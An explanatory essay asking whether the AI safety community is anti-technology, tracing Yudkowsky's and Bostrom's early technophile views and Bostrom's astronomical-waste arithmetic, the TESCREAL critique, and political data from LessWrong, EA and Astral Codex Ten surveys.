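# Is the AI safety community anti-technology? The political and philosophical views of safety researchers

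## What "anti-technology" could mean and whose views are at issue

The AI safety community consists of the people who work on, fund or campaign about severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The most serious is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Some members do technical research, some write policy, and some want a pause, meaning a halt or sharp slowdown in building the most capable systems. Hostile critics call them "doomers", "decels" (from "deceleration") or Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. The original Luddites may not have opposed technology themselves. The Spectator, discussing Brian Merchant's history of the movement, calls them "anti-exploitation" rather than anti-technology. But critics who use the word as an insult are accusing people who warn about AI of being against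 technology.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the accusation in October 2023. According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" describes a six-decade campaign "against technology and against life" and lists "existential risk" among its names, along with sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle. Andreessen wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* instead argues that anyone who thinks progress is a moral good must accept that some people are "a fundamental moral evil". It treats the "dangerous fringe" that wants AI research slowed as the latest in a series of threats running from Galileo's censors to the anti-nuclear movement.

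*Are you anti-technology?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the site for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superintelligent AI, answers "No". Yudkowsky and Soares say that they publicly champion nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), human intelligence augmentation and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They would even applaud some technology that hurt bystanders, such as the coal that industrialised London and damaged its inhabitants' lungs. They think AI is different because its developers are gambling with the whole human species.

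"Anti-technology" can mean disliking technology in general, wanting AI in particular to be slowed, or supporting policies that would in fact reduce progress, whether or not they are meant to. Safety researchers and the people who call them anti-technology are often arguing about different meanings. A person can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others, and each requires different evidence.

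### Disliking technology, slowing AI, and slowing progress by accident

A general dislike of technology is an attitude, so the obvious way to look for it is to ask people whether technology has on balance improved human life, or whether they expect the next fifty years of invention to do more good than harm. The answers mean little without a comparison group, since "anti-technology" is a relative term, and a result that looks gloomy beside venture capitalists' answers may look cheerful beside the general public's. People can also tailor their answers, because anyone who has heard the Luddite charge knows which reply refutes it. Yudkowsky and Soares's list of favoured technologies has this weakness, since they were describing themselves in response to an accusation, although *If Anyone Builds It* does concede, in its favour, that some of the positions are unpopular with the readers it expects.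 What people fund, lobby for and vote for on nuclear power, genetically modified crops, vaccines or housing is better evidence because it requires some sacrifice, and it counts for most where it predates the quarrel over AI.

The wish to slow AI is easier to measure but harder to interpret, because people hold it for different reasons. *The Technology Bucket Error*, an essay from July 2023, describes two starting points in the debate about AI risk. Some people are wary even of AI that works as intended, because they distrust social change and fear a life of too much convenience and artificiality. Others usually think it wrong to interfere with technological progress. The essay borrows the term "bucket error" from Anna Salamon, who used it for the mistake of treating separate concepts as one. It argues that people make this mistake with "technology", a word that covers ploughs, glucose monitors,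 computer viruses and chemical weapons, since knowing someone's opinion of one tells us very little about their opinion of another.

A commenter under the essay made the fair objection that many people, plausibly a majority, have a pessimistic bias about new technologies, which probably affects how they see AI risk. If the commenter is right, a general dislike of technology and the wish to slow AI are correlated, even though a person could logically have one without the other. Finding out how strongly they are correlated among AI safety people requires data on what the same individuals think about other technologies.

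*Conflicted on AI Politics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favors slowing AI down, which puts it on the same side as many of AI's other critics. But it also says that the habit of dwelling on the downsides of every change has done real harm in housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* argues that AI safety researchers are philosophically much closer to researchers who make AI more capable than environmentalists are to fossil fuel companies, because both groups of researchers want a technological utopia in the long run. This is an insider's impression, which attitude surveys could test.

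Political writing tends to blur the difference between objecting to data centres and fearing that AI will destroy the world. The conservative magazine City Journal describes a "bipartisan reactionary political movement" that expects AI to despoil the world and potentially destroy it, and predicts a wave of "technophobic activist groups" like the residents who stopped a data centre in New Brunswick, New Jersey. People who complain of despoiling are typically neighbours of a building, while alignment researchers worry about destruction, and a person may hold either view without the other.

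People can slow technological progress by accident, without disliking technology. Nuclear power is the standard example. From the New World argues that campaigners in the 1970s promised sensible guardrails and won the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which together amounted to a de facto 50-year ban on nuclear energy. This is overstated, since the commission licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012 and both now run, but the argument still holds if the rules did far more damage than their advocates said they would. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a 2026 letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead blames oil companies for spreading fear of a rival energy source. It says millions of people died prematurely from air pollution as a result, and warns that something similar could happen with AI.

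The Roots of Progress, a publication that studies how material progress happens, observes that opposition to new technology tends to attract a "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition, in which people with honest worries about safety end up allied with firms that want to keep competitors out. The people with honest worries may love technology and still help to pass a bad law. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) makes a milder charge against AI safety in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, addressed to the author of the blog Astral Codex Ten. He grants that the dangers of AI are real but objects that "doomerism may be counterproductive". His objection is about the effects of doomerism, so listing the technologies that Alexander likes would not answer it.

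Answering it requires an economic argument that estimates the benefits lost with each year of delay, how much the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe, and how likely a temporary restriction is to outlast its purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make existential risk a subject of study, emphasizes the lost benefits. In a passage quoted in segyges's *Against Doom and Pause AI*, he writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive is on course to die anyway. Andreessen's manifesto makes a similar argument about the deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics that AI could prevent. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that his case would have been powerful if he had stopped there, before the list of enemies. The criticism is apt, because the argument about preventable deaths depends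 on the numbers, while the list of enemies is a claim about other people's motives.

### The people behind the label

Answers to even a well-chosen question are useless if it is unclear who gave them. The AI safety community has several overlapping parts, and Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* notes that its members may share neither motives nor backgrounds.

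Alignment researchers do technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They work at universities, non-profit institutes and companies. Policy staff at think tanks, advocacy organisations and government bodies draft rules and argue for them. Safety staff at AI companies test models and design safeguards, and many of them are also alignment researchers. But they are paid by firms whose main activity other members of the community would like to halt, and this alone could make their answers different.

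Beyond these professionals, a much larger group of people reads rationalist and effective altruist writing, and most of them have no job in the field. The rationalist community grew up around the forum LessWrong and the blog now called Astral Codex Ten, and much of the early AI safety field came out of it. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it supplies a large share of AI safety's staff and money. There are few funders, but a single one, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), can influence the field more than thousands of readers.

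Protest groups such as PauseAI campaign publicly for a halt and recruit well beyond the technical world. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how differently AI safety insiders and ordinary opponents of AI can react to violence. After an attack whose alleged perpetrator had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server, some ordinary opponents celebrated, while insiders condemned it. Messages on an open server are poor evidence of the views of the group that runs it, and PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

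Journalists draw the AI safety community's borders in different ways. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions from September 2026, separates effective altruists, who mostly supply funding, from "safetyists", who do research and call publicly for regulation. It classes Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, although he fits its definition of a safetyist because he co-founded a research institute and campaigns against superintelligence. The guide treats AI ethics as a separate camp, concerned with harms AI already causes, such as biased facial recognition and mass surveillance. That division has blurred. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* criticises groups with concerns smaller than human extinction for taking over the name "AI safety". It reports that some of the name's original holders denounce the newcomers as Luddites,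 an insult also used against the wider coalition, while others favour alliances of convenience.

Survey results from one part of a movement can mislead when applied to another part or to the whole. Suppose that a movement has 100 alignment researchers and 900 members of a protest group, and that 80 of the researchers and 360 of the protesters say technology has made life better. A poll of only the researchers would suggest that 80% of the movement holds this view, when the true figure is 44%. A poll of only the protesters would find 40%, which is close to the figure for the movement but half the figure for the researchers. If 70% of each group also wanted AI slowed, a survey that asked only about that would miss how differently they view technology.

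Real studies are easy to misread in the same way. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at major conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. The survey covered the risks of AI, but its respondents did AI research of any sort, so it is easy to misquote as a survey of safety researchers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts. These can show the range of opinion and the reasoning behind it, but they are too few for percentages, and they covered the field's strategic landscape, not its view of technology at large. Surveys of alignment researchers also exist, and they need the same care.

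### Neighbouring movements, and the trouble with left and right

Several political and intellectual currents come up whenever people argue about this community, partly because some of its members belong to them.

Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress has been, and will probably remain, a main source of human welfare. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis summarizes Andreessen's version as optimism about technology and economic growth, combined with an embrace of innovation and markets. The embrace of markets is an addition to the basic view, which doesn't include a position on who should own or regulate what.

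Progress studies is a movement that investigates the causes of scientific and economic progress in order to speed it up. Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen named it in 2019.

The abundance movement is a political effort to produce more housing, energy, infrastructure and science, mainly by removing barriers to building. Supporters of YIMBY ("yes in my backyard"), its counterpart in housing, want cities to permit many more homes. Attitudes to housing show whether a person's instinct is to let things be built or to stop them, even though housing is hardly a technology in the everyday sense.

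Libertarians favour individual liberty, free markets and a small state. Survey respondents choose the label for themselves, so it reflects how they see their politics and not any particular opinion about technology.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the view that AI and technology should advance as fast as possible with little restraint. It later became a campaign against the AI safety community. Texas Public Radio distinguishes it from the "tech right", which also wants AI unregulated but bases its case on American dominance and the race with China.

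Surveys often include a left-right scale, but a person's score on it is a poor substitute for their views on technology. The score mostly summarises opinions about taxes, redistribution and social questions, and two people with the same score may disagree completely about nuclear power. People on the same side of the scale also disagree about AI. In September 2026 Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the same conference in Washington to demand restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and China cut off from American AI. Trump and his advisers, who are on the right like Bannon, overwhelmingly favour faster development. One reader of *The Technology Bucket Error* remarked that being pro-technology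 except for AI is an "idiosyncratic" position that matches no standard ideology. If so, a standard political scale will not identify the people who hold it.

Attitudes to the state are no better a proxy for attitudes to technology. Fortune (2023) read Andreessen's manifesto as above all a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism, but a reader could reject the capitalism and still share the enthusiasm for technology. From the New World is hostile to regulators but credits Operation Warp Speed, a federal programme, with saving mRNA vaccines from stagnation. If Anyone Builds It starts from the libertarian premise that informed volunteers may risk their own lives on a mad invention, but opposes building superintelligence because that would risk everyone else's lives too.

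## The 1990s to 2008: founders who wanted technology to advance faster

Some of the first people to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone were impatient to build it. In the 1990s they met on internet mailing lists for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human lives and abilities far beyond natural limits. One list belonged to the extropians, a largely libertarian group of transhumanists named after "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy. Its subscribers discussed life extension, uploading (copying a mind into a computer) and molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom.

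They also discussed the Singularity, the creation of intelligence greater than human. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. He then asked whether humanity could avoid this and, if not, whether it could guide events in order to survive.

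Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who were both on the extropian list, later did more than almost anyone to make AI risk a field of study. In 1998, Yudkowsky was a self-taught 19-year-old and Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association.

### Why Yudkowsky wanted to hurry

In December 1998 Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed on the list about whether a superintelligence would be moral. Bostrom doubted it would be. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind might recognise what was good and still have no motive to do it, and that plenty of humans were both intelligent and wicked. He wanted its builders to give it strong moral drives, including a high regard for human survival, and to take as many precautions as time allowed. He accepted "sooner is better" as a rule of thumb, with exceptions.

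Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that people who wrote their own values into a machine would make mistakes, and that the mistakes might grow with its intelligence until they produced something worse than extinction. He wanted to program the machine to look for correct answers and to leave morality to it. He even thought it would be immoral to make sure that the machine was kind to humans. He thought delay always did harm, though how much depended on the circumstances. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop but that might run people over if they tried to slow it down.

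His confidence came partly from an argument he had constructed in 1997 and later criticised in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of autobiographical essays from 2008. He reasoned that if life had no meaning, every outcome would have a value of zero, so this possibility added nothing to the expected value of any action and couldn't favour one over another. People could therefore act as if life had a meaning. Humans had failed to agree on what it was, so they needed a superintelligence to find out. If someone objected that the superintelligence might wipe out humanity, then either wiping out humanity was right, or nothing was right and the objection had no force.

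Ignoring a term that is the same for every action is mathematically valid, but the argument fails because it assumes that any mind able to work out what is right would feel bound to do it, an assumption Bostrom had questioned. Yudkowsky later admitted that he hadn't thought to state his assumptions about what "right" meant, let alone test them.

Yudkowsky's upbringing also inclined him to want faster technological progress. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalls his father saying that if the present system had existed a hundred years earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which Jerry Pournelle argued against predictions that the Earth was running out of resources and against people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. He grew up dividing people into scientists and engineers, who had raised living standards,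 and those who had opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines.

Yudkowsky dates his first doubts, which were about nanotechnology, to 1997 or 1998. Other enthusiasts were saying that it would be easy to defend against nanotechnological weapons, and some imagined unassailable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. During this argument he noticed for the first time that technology could end intelligent life on Earth. But he concluded that AI had to advance at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

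Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed building a "seed AI" by 2010, and preferably by 2005. It would be less intelligent than a human at first but able to redesign itself repeatedly. Open-source volunteers and a new commercial AI industry would help to develop it. He hoped for "no interference from politicians", and he advised supporters to fight any regulation of AI or, if they lost, to evade it. He thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China. In 2023 he called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, a much stricter measure than the rules he had earlier planned to evade.

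### What changed his mind

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in July 2000, originally planned to build the seed AI itself. He soon began working on how to give such a machine a morality, at first as a precaution in case his argument about the meaning of life was wrong. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features that a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology might differ from a human's. By then he had dropped the open-source plan, but he still expected to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

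In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he describes looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 proposals and realising that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have killed everyone, including him. He had come to think that only a tiny fraction of possible designs would have good results. If so, not knowing whether a design is dangerous is no reason to expect it to be safe. Other AI researchers told him that he couldn't be certain their projects would fail, and he thought they sounded like people defending a lottery ticket. He decided that the only safe policy for someone as ignorant as he had been was to refuse to proceed until he positively knew that doing so was safe.

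Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He expected that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race and have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky answered that his rivals wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had found, which looked to him like "automatic killers". Legg's objection is serious, since a cautious project that finishes second may protect nobody, but it concerns how to reach a goal that both men shared.

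In late 2002, Yudkowsky lost his faith that the future would turn out well however carelessly people built a superintelligence. He exaggerated the change when he wrote in September 2008 that his "childhood technophilia finally broke" at that time. In December 2002 he said he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, if they had at least $100 million a year and a way around the legal problems with the FDA, the American drug regulator. He was still complaining about the FDA in *Raised in Technophilia*, also published in September 2008, where he cited an estimate that its longer approval process prevented 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful medicines and caused at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. He also still saw good reason to be "allergic" to people who solemnly announce that technology has risks as well as benefits.

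Yudkowsky's 1998 email and 1999 plan are good evidence of his early enthusiasm because he wrote them at the time. His account of his conversion is weaker evidence because he wrote it six years later, and he admitted that he didn't trust his memory and found his old writings too painful to reread. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at every stage of his career. If so, that is a reason to doubt both his early optimism and his later pessimism, but it isn't evidence that he disliked technology.

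### Bostrom's arithmetic of delay

Bostrom had no comparable conversion, since he had urged precautions since at least 1998. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) combined his enthusiasm for technology and his fear of catastrophe in one calculation.

Bostrom begins by estimating what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might get 10⁴² computer operations per second out of each star, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. That would be enough to simulate 10³⁸ people at a time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives. A century has roughly three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses about 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom repeats the calculation with ten billion biological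 humans around each star, and the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

An accelerationist could accept the argument up to this point. If these lives would be worth living and creating them is good, then settling space one second sooner does more good than almost any charity could.

But Bostrom also considers the possibility that humanity never settles space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

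A simplified calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Let P be the probability that humanity eventually settles the supercluster, T the number of years for which it could use the stars, and d the delay. The expected benefit is proportional to P × (T − d). Suppose that T is one billion years and that extra caution raises P from 80% to 81%. Without the extra caution, the expected benefit is 0.80 × 1 billion, or 800 million years. With it, the expected benefit is higher as long as the delay is under about 12 million years. With the same numbers, a fifty-year pause would be worthwhile if it raised P by more than one in 25 million.

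Both halves of the argument assume that a technological future would be immensely valuable, which makes delay a serious loss and extinction a far greater one. Bostrom sees the unused energy of the stars as a wasted resource. An environmentalist who sees nothing wrong with leaving the stars alone would have little reason to accept either conclusion.

Bostrom's calculation supports caution only if going slower makes catastrophe less likely. In 1999 Yudkowsky believed that going slower would let nanotechnology destroy humanity before superintelligence arrived, and if he was right, the calculation supported racing. By late 2002 he thought that a carelessly built superintelligence would be fatal, which under the same calculation was a reason to stop, so he could reverse his policy without changing his goal. It also matters which technologies slow down, and Bostrom had proposed "differential technological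 development", which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay warned that such reasoning might lead to opposition to everything. Even the water wheel has some tiny chance of leading to humanity's downfall, he wrote, so why not delay every invention until someone has proved it completely safe? He compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The worry is fair, because the numbers are so large that the slightest risk can outweigh any ordinary benefit. But delaying the water wheel could also raise the risk of extinction, for instance by leaving people too poor to deal with another threat. Justifying a delay would require evidence about which risk is larger, and nobody has that evidence for water wheels.

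Bostrom's main argument depends just as much on its moral assumptions. It treats the creation of happy people as a benefit, counts each person's welfare in full however many others exist, and gives future lives as much weight as present ones, though he thinks somewhat weaker assumptions would also suffice. He then considers a "person-affecting" view, on which the people who matter are mainly those who already exist or will exist anyway. If nobody now alive will see space settlement, extinction is bad on this view because it would shorten each living person's life by about 40 years. Reducing the risk of extinction is then one important cause among several, comparable to reducing poverty or disease. If some people now alive might survive to enjoy the benefits of settlement, speed becomes important, because they could otherwise die of old age first. A person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh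 that risk against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in his later work on the timing of superintelligence.

Readers have mostly remembered the cautious half of the paper. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from humanity expanding late, but according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase in arguments about the long-term future typically mean the loss from humanity never expanding.

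### The shared utopia and its critics

In an essay for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger writes that AI safety researchers and the people making AI more capable share a vision of technological utopia. He says both groups think the most useful tool for building it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly everything a human mind can. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to align such a system with human values. If anything, he finds the safety researchers' futurism more extreme.

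Heninger divides environmentalists by their attitude to energy. Some want less economic activity, and others want abundant energy from sources such as nuclear or solar power. A smaller group accepts fossil fuels and tries to make them cleaner, by scrubbing sulphur from coal smoke or designing pipelines that leak less. Heninger compares AI safety researchers to this last group, whose members he could imagine founding a fracking company. He thinks the comparison explains why safety researchers regularly join or start AI companies, and why their work often makes AI more capable.

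The comparison fits a safety researcher at an AI company better than it fits a campaigner for a halt, though some campaigners share the utopian hope. Heninger cites a 2022 essay by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*. Soares later co-wrote the book against building superintelligence. Heninger is less convinced that AGI is necessary. He would like more people to pursue space travel, longer lives and cures for disease without assuming that AGI must come first.

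Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres cite the same history to criticize these people as too devoted to technology. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority), according to the *TESCREAL* page of DAIR, Gebru's research institute.

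Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their view, the movement produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and its members talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, for which people can write safety protocols. Heninger wants something similar, although he shares much of the futurism that they condemn.

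Some of the early record supports them. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky planned to transform everyone's life but treated most people's consent as a public relations problem. He wanted to win over programmers and internet tycoons first and hoped that politicians would stay out of the way. He listed "truck drivers who've lost their jobs" and the "urban poor" among the groups whose reactions his side needed to worry about.

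The claim about eugenics needs more evidence than a historical connection. Transhumanists and eugenicists have both wanted to improve human abilities, but wanting to offer people enhancement doesn't imply support for the coercion and racism that discredited eugenics. An argument's origin also doesn't determine whether it is sound, so someone who accepted the whole history would still have to address Bostrom's calculations.

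Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. The 1998 exchange supports that doubt, because the label covers both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who disagreed at the time about whether to rush. Globaia's summary of Gebru and Torres's definitions adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection. Gebru and Torres can accept this, since their claim is about the ideas driving the race to AGI, but it limits what we can infer from the label about any particular safety researcher. Their charge that talk of safety helps people evade accountability is most plausible against companies that promise safety while they build AGI, and much less plausible against people who ask governments to stop everyone from building it, including their own friends.

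Gebru and Torres's criticism doesn't refute the people who call AI safety anti-technology, since utopians can also slow progress by accident.

### From the founders to later recruits

Yudkowsky's early views reached later readers through LessWrong. According to the EA Forum's history of the site, he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on the blog Overcoming Bias from 2006, and he used his posts there as LessWrong's first content when he founded it in 2009. Those posts included his essays about his technophile childhood and his change of mind, which a researcher who came to AI safety through LessWrong may well have read.

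A researcher hired since 2020 may equally have come from a machine learning degree, a government job or an AI company without ever visiting the site. Those who did read the essays may not have agreed with them. People can also adopt a conclusion without the reasons that first led to it. A new recruit can want AI slowed because they think it might cause human extinction, without caring whether anyone settles the Virgo Supercluster.

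The founders may have attracted people who shared their enthusiasm for technology, but also people who already distrusted it and were drawn by the warnings. Nothing written before 2009 can show which effect was stronger. The early documents do show that Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's fear of AI grew out of their high hopes for technology, so it is wrong to say the field began with a general hostility to progress. But these documents reflect the views of two unusual men, and many people now working in the field were children at the time.

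## 2009 to 2025: politics in surveys of LessWrong readers and effective altruists

LessWrong users have surveyed one another in most years since the site opened in 2009. Their census is the longest record of the politics of people around AI safety, and it includes many people who arrived after the founders had changed their minds. Volunteers run it, and anyone who sees the link can answer. It received 166 responses in 2009, 1,090 in 2011, 3,083 in 2016, about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020.

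The early censuses offered libertarian, liberal, conservative, socialist and communist as political labels. In one of them, 97% of respondents chose liberal, libertarian or socialist. A follow-up survey of about 120 readers used finer categories. The largest group, at 31%, chose a category that combined left-libertarians, moderate liberals outside the United States and "liberaltarians", who mix liberal and libertarian views. Another 28% were American-style liberals, progressives or social democrats. Only 9% were anarcho-capitalists, who want no state, or minarchists, who want one that does little beyond policing, courts and defence. LessWrong readers who choose "libertarian" may therefore range from people who want to abolish the government to liberals who like markets.

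The list of labels later grew. "Social democrat" replaced "socialist" in 2014, and by 2022 respondents could choose either, along with several smaller groups.

| Census | Responses | Answered on politics | Libertarian | Liberal | Social democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 186 | 165 | 56 (33.9%) | 45 (27.3%) | 27 (16.4%) |
| 2023 | 558 | 493 | 124 (25.2%) | 159 (32.3%) | 110 (22.3%) |
| 2024 | 279 | 258 | 71 (27.5%) | 94 (36.4%) | 46 (17.8%) |

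Conservatives were rare throughout, with 3 people in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 13 in 2024.

### Did libertarians lose ground?

Libertarians were the largest group in 2022, but their share fell by about 8.8 percentage points in 2023, and they came second to liberals. If both censuses were random samples, the variance of each share would be p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n is the number of people who answered. The standard error of the change would be the square root of the sum of the two variances, or about 4.2 points, which makes the fall 2.1 standard errors. Random samples from an unchanged population would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about 3.5% of the time.

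That looks like modest evidence of a real fall, but the 2022 form had a flaw. According to *2022 Survey Results*, the organiser accidentally let people who chose "Other" type in their own label. He later suspected this had split the vote and kept liberals out of first place. The mistake can't have had much effect, because only ten people appear under "Other". If all ten had chosen "liberal", libertarians would still have led by 56 to 55, and their share would still have been 33.9%.

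A more serious problem is that different people answered each year. In 2023 the organiser asked podcasts and other groups to advertise the census, and 91 people found it through the chat service Discord. In 2024 he promoted it less, and more than half of the respondents had taken an earlier census, compared with a quarter in 2022. A standard error measures only the chance variation in random sampling, and these respondents were not a random sample. Libertarians may have become less common on LessWrong between 2022 and 2023, or the new respondents may have come from places with fewer of them. Chance alone could easily have produced the small rise in 2024.

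The same caution applies to the claim, sometimes made on LessWrong, that rationalists have moved to the right. The conservative share rose from 2% to 5% between 2023 and 2024, but that 5% was 13 people, and the liberal share rose too.

The labels also fit American party politics badly. About half of the respondents live in the United States, and these respondents are more often social democrats and less often libertarians than those in the census as a whole. *2022 Survey Results* contains two counts of American party affiliation. Both list 36 Democrats, but one lists 2 Republicans and the other lists 7. Only one person appears under the Libertarian Party, although 56 people in the census called themselves libertarians.

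### Effective altruists and readers of Astral Codex Ten

Effective altruists are further to the left. In the 2022 EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs, about 37% called themselves left and 40% centre-left. In the 2024 edition, with 2,078 respondents, the two groups together made up 70%. Another 11.9% chose centre, 7.3% libertarian, and 4.5% right or centre-right.

One reader of the 2024 results suspected that people on the left had quit the movement after its recent scandals. Rethink Priorities checked this by tracking individual respondents from the 2022 survey to the 2024 one. Of the 228 people who called themselves left in 2022 and gave a political answer again in 2024, 154 still called themselves left and 61 had moved to the centre-left. About 77% of the left dropped out of the data between the surveys, not much more than the 73% of the centre-left and 74%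 of the centre who did. The figure for the centre-right was 85%, but that group had only 61 people in 2022. Part of the decline in the left therefore came from people who now called themselves centre-left, and there is little sign that people on the left quit the movement in large numbers.

In the EA Survey, "libertarian" is an alternative to a place on the left-right scale. A person who favours free markets, open immigration and a generous welfare state could reasonably choose "centre-left" there and "libertarian" in the LessWrong survey. These figures therefore do not show that libertarians are more than three times as common on LessWrong as in effective altruism.

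The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a much larger survey, with 5,981 respondents in *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) and 5,975 in *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025). In the 2024 data, nearly 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left half of the political spectrum. Their most common labels were liberal, social democratic and libertarian, in that order. Readers who identified with LessWrong were more often liberal and more often libertarian than other respondents, and less often conservative. Among those who identified as effective altruists, almost half were liberals, 30.5% were social democrats and 15.3% were libertarians. The libertarian share is about twice that in the EA Survey, partly because the question was different and probably also because effective altruists who read Astral Codex Ten are closer to the rationalists.

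The 2025 survey also shows that a blog's commenters can be very unrepresentative of its readers. Commenters on the blog's posts about crime seemed almost unanimous in demanding harsher punishment, yet 86% of survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. Donald Trump's favourability rose after his election victory, but only from 4.3% to 7.4%. The community's most insistent commenters, on crime or on AI, could therefore be a misleading guide to its politics.

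All three surveys find few conservatives, but these results aren't independent, because the surveys partly count the same people. In 2022, 48% of LessWrong respondents had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey. In 2023, 28% of LessWrong respondents considered themselves effective altruists and another 35% said "sorta".

### What they were asked about technology

The reported results of the LessWrong censuses from 2022 to 2024 include answers to a few questions on immigration, growth, regulation and genetically modified crops. They include nothing on nuclear power or housing, although AI safety's largest funder has paid for campaigns to build more homes.

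In 2022 respondents rated their views on several issues from 1 to 5. On immigration, where 5 meant open, the average was 4.1 and more than half chose 5. On taxes and the minimum wage, where 5 meant higher, the averages were 2.7 and 2.8, slightly below the midpoint. Respondents tended to doubt the "great stagnation", the idea that innovation and growth have slowed since about the 1970s, giving it an average of 2.4. But someone could believe that innovation and growth have not slowed and still want less of them.

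Respondents to the 2023 census rated their agreement with a set of statements, again on a scale up to 5. "Genetically modified organisms will make farming more effective in the future" averaged 4.6 among 400 people, one of the highest scores in the set. Respondents mostly disagreed that people should eat seasonal local food to save the environment (2.3) and that "the government knows well how to balance costs and benefits" (2.0). They leaned towards disagreeing that Elon Musk's plan to colonise Mars is a useless vanity project (2.6).

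Genetically modified crops are a good test of opposition to technology because much of the environmental movement has opposed them. The wording of the census question weakens the test, since a person can expect a crop to raise yields and still object to it. There is also no comparable answer from the general public, so the census can't show how unusual LessWrong readers are.

Respondents' actions are better evidence of their attitudes to technology than the statements they agree with. In the 2024 census, 13 of 262 people (5%) had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork, and another 25% wanted to sign up. Cryonics costs money and invites ridicule, and only a few thousand people in the world have arranged it. In the same census, 59% used chatbots or similar AI systems at least once a day, and only eight people had never used one directly. Respondents were also worried about the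 future, and on average put the probability of a global catastrophe at 39%.

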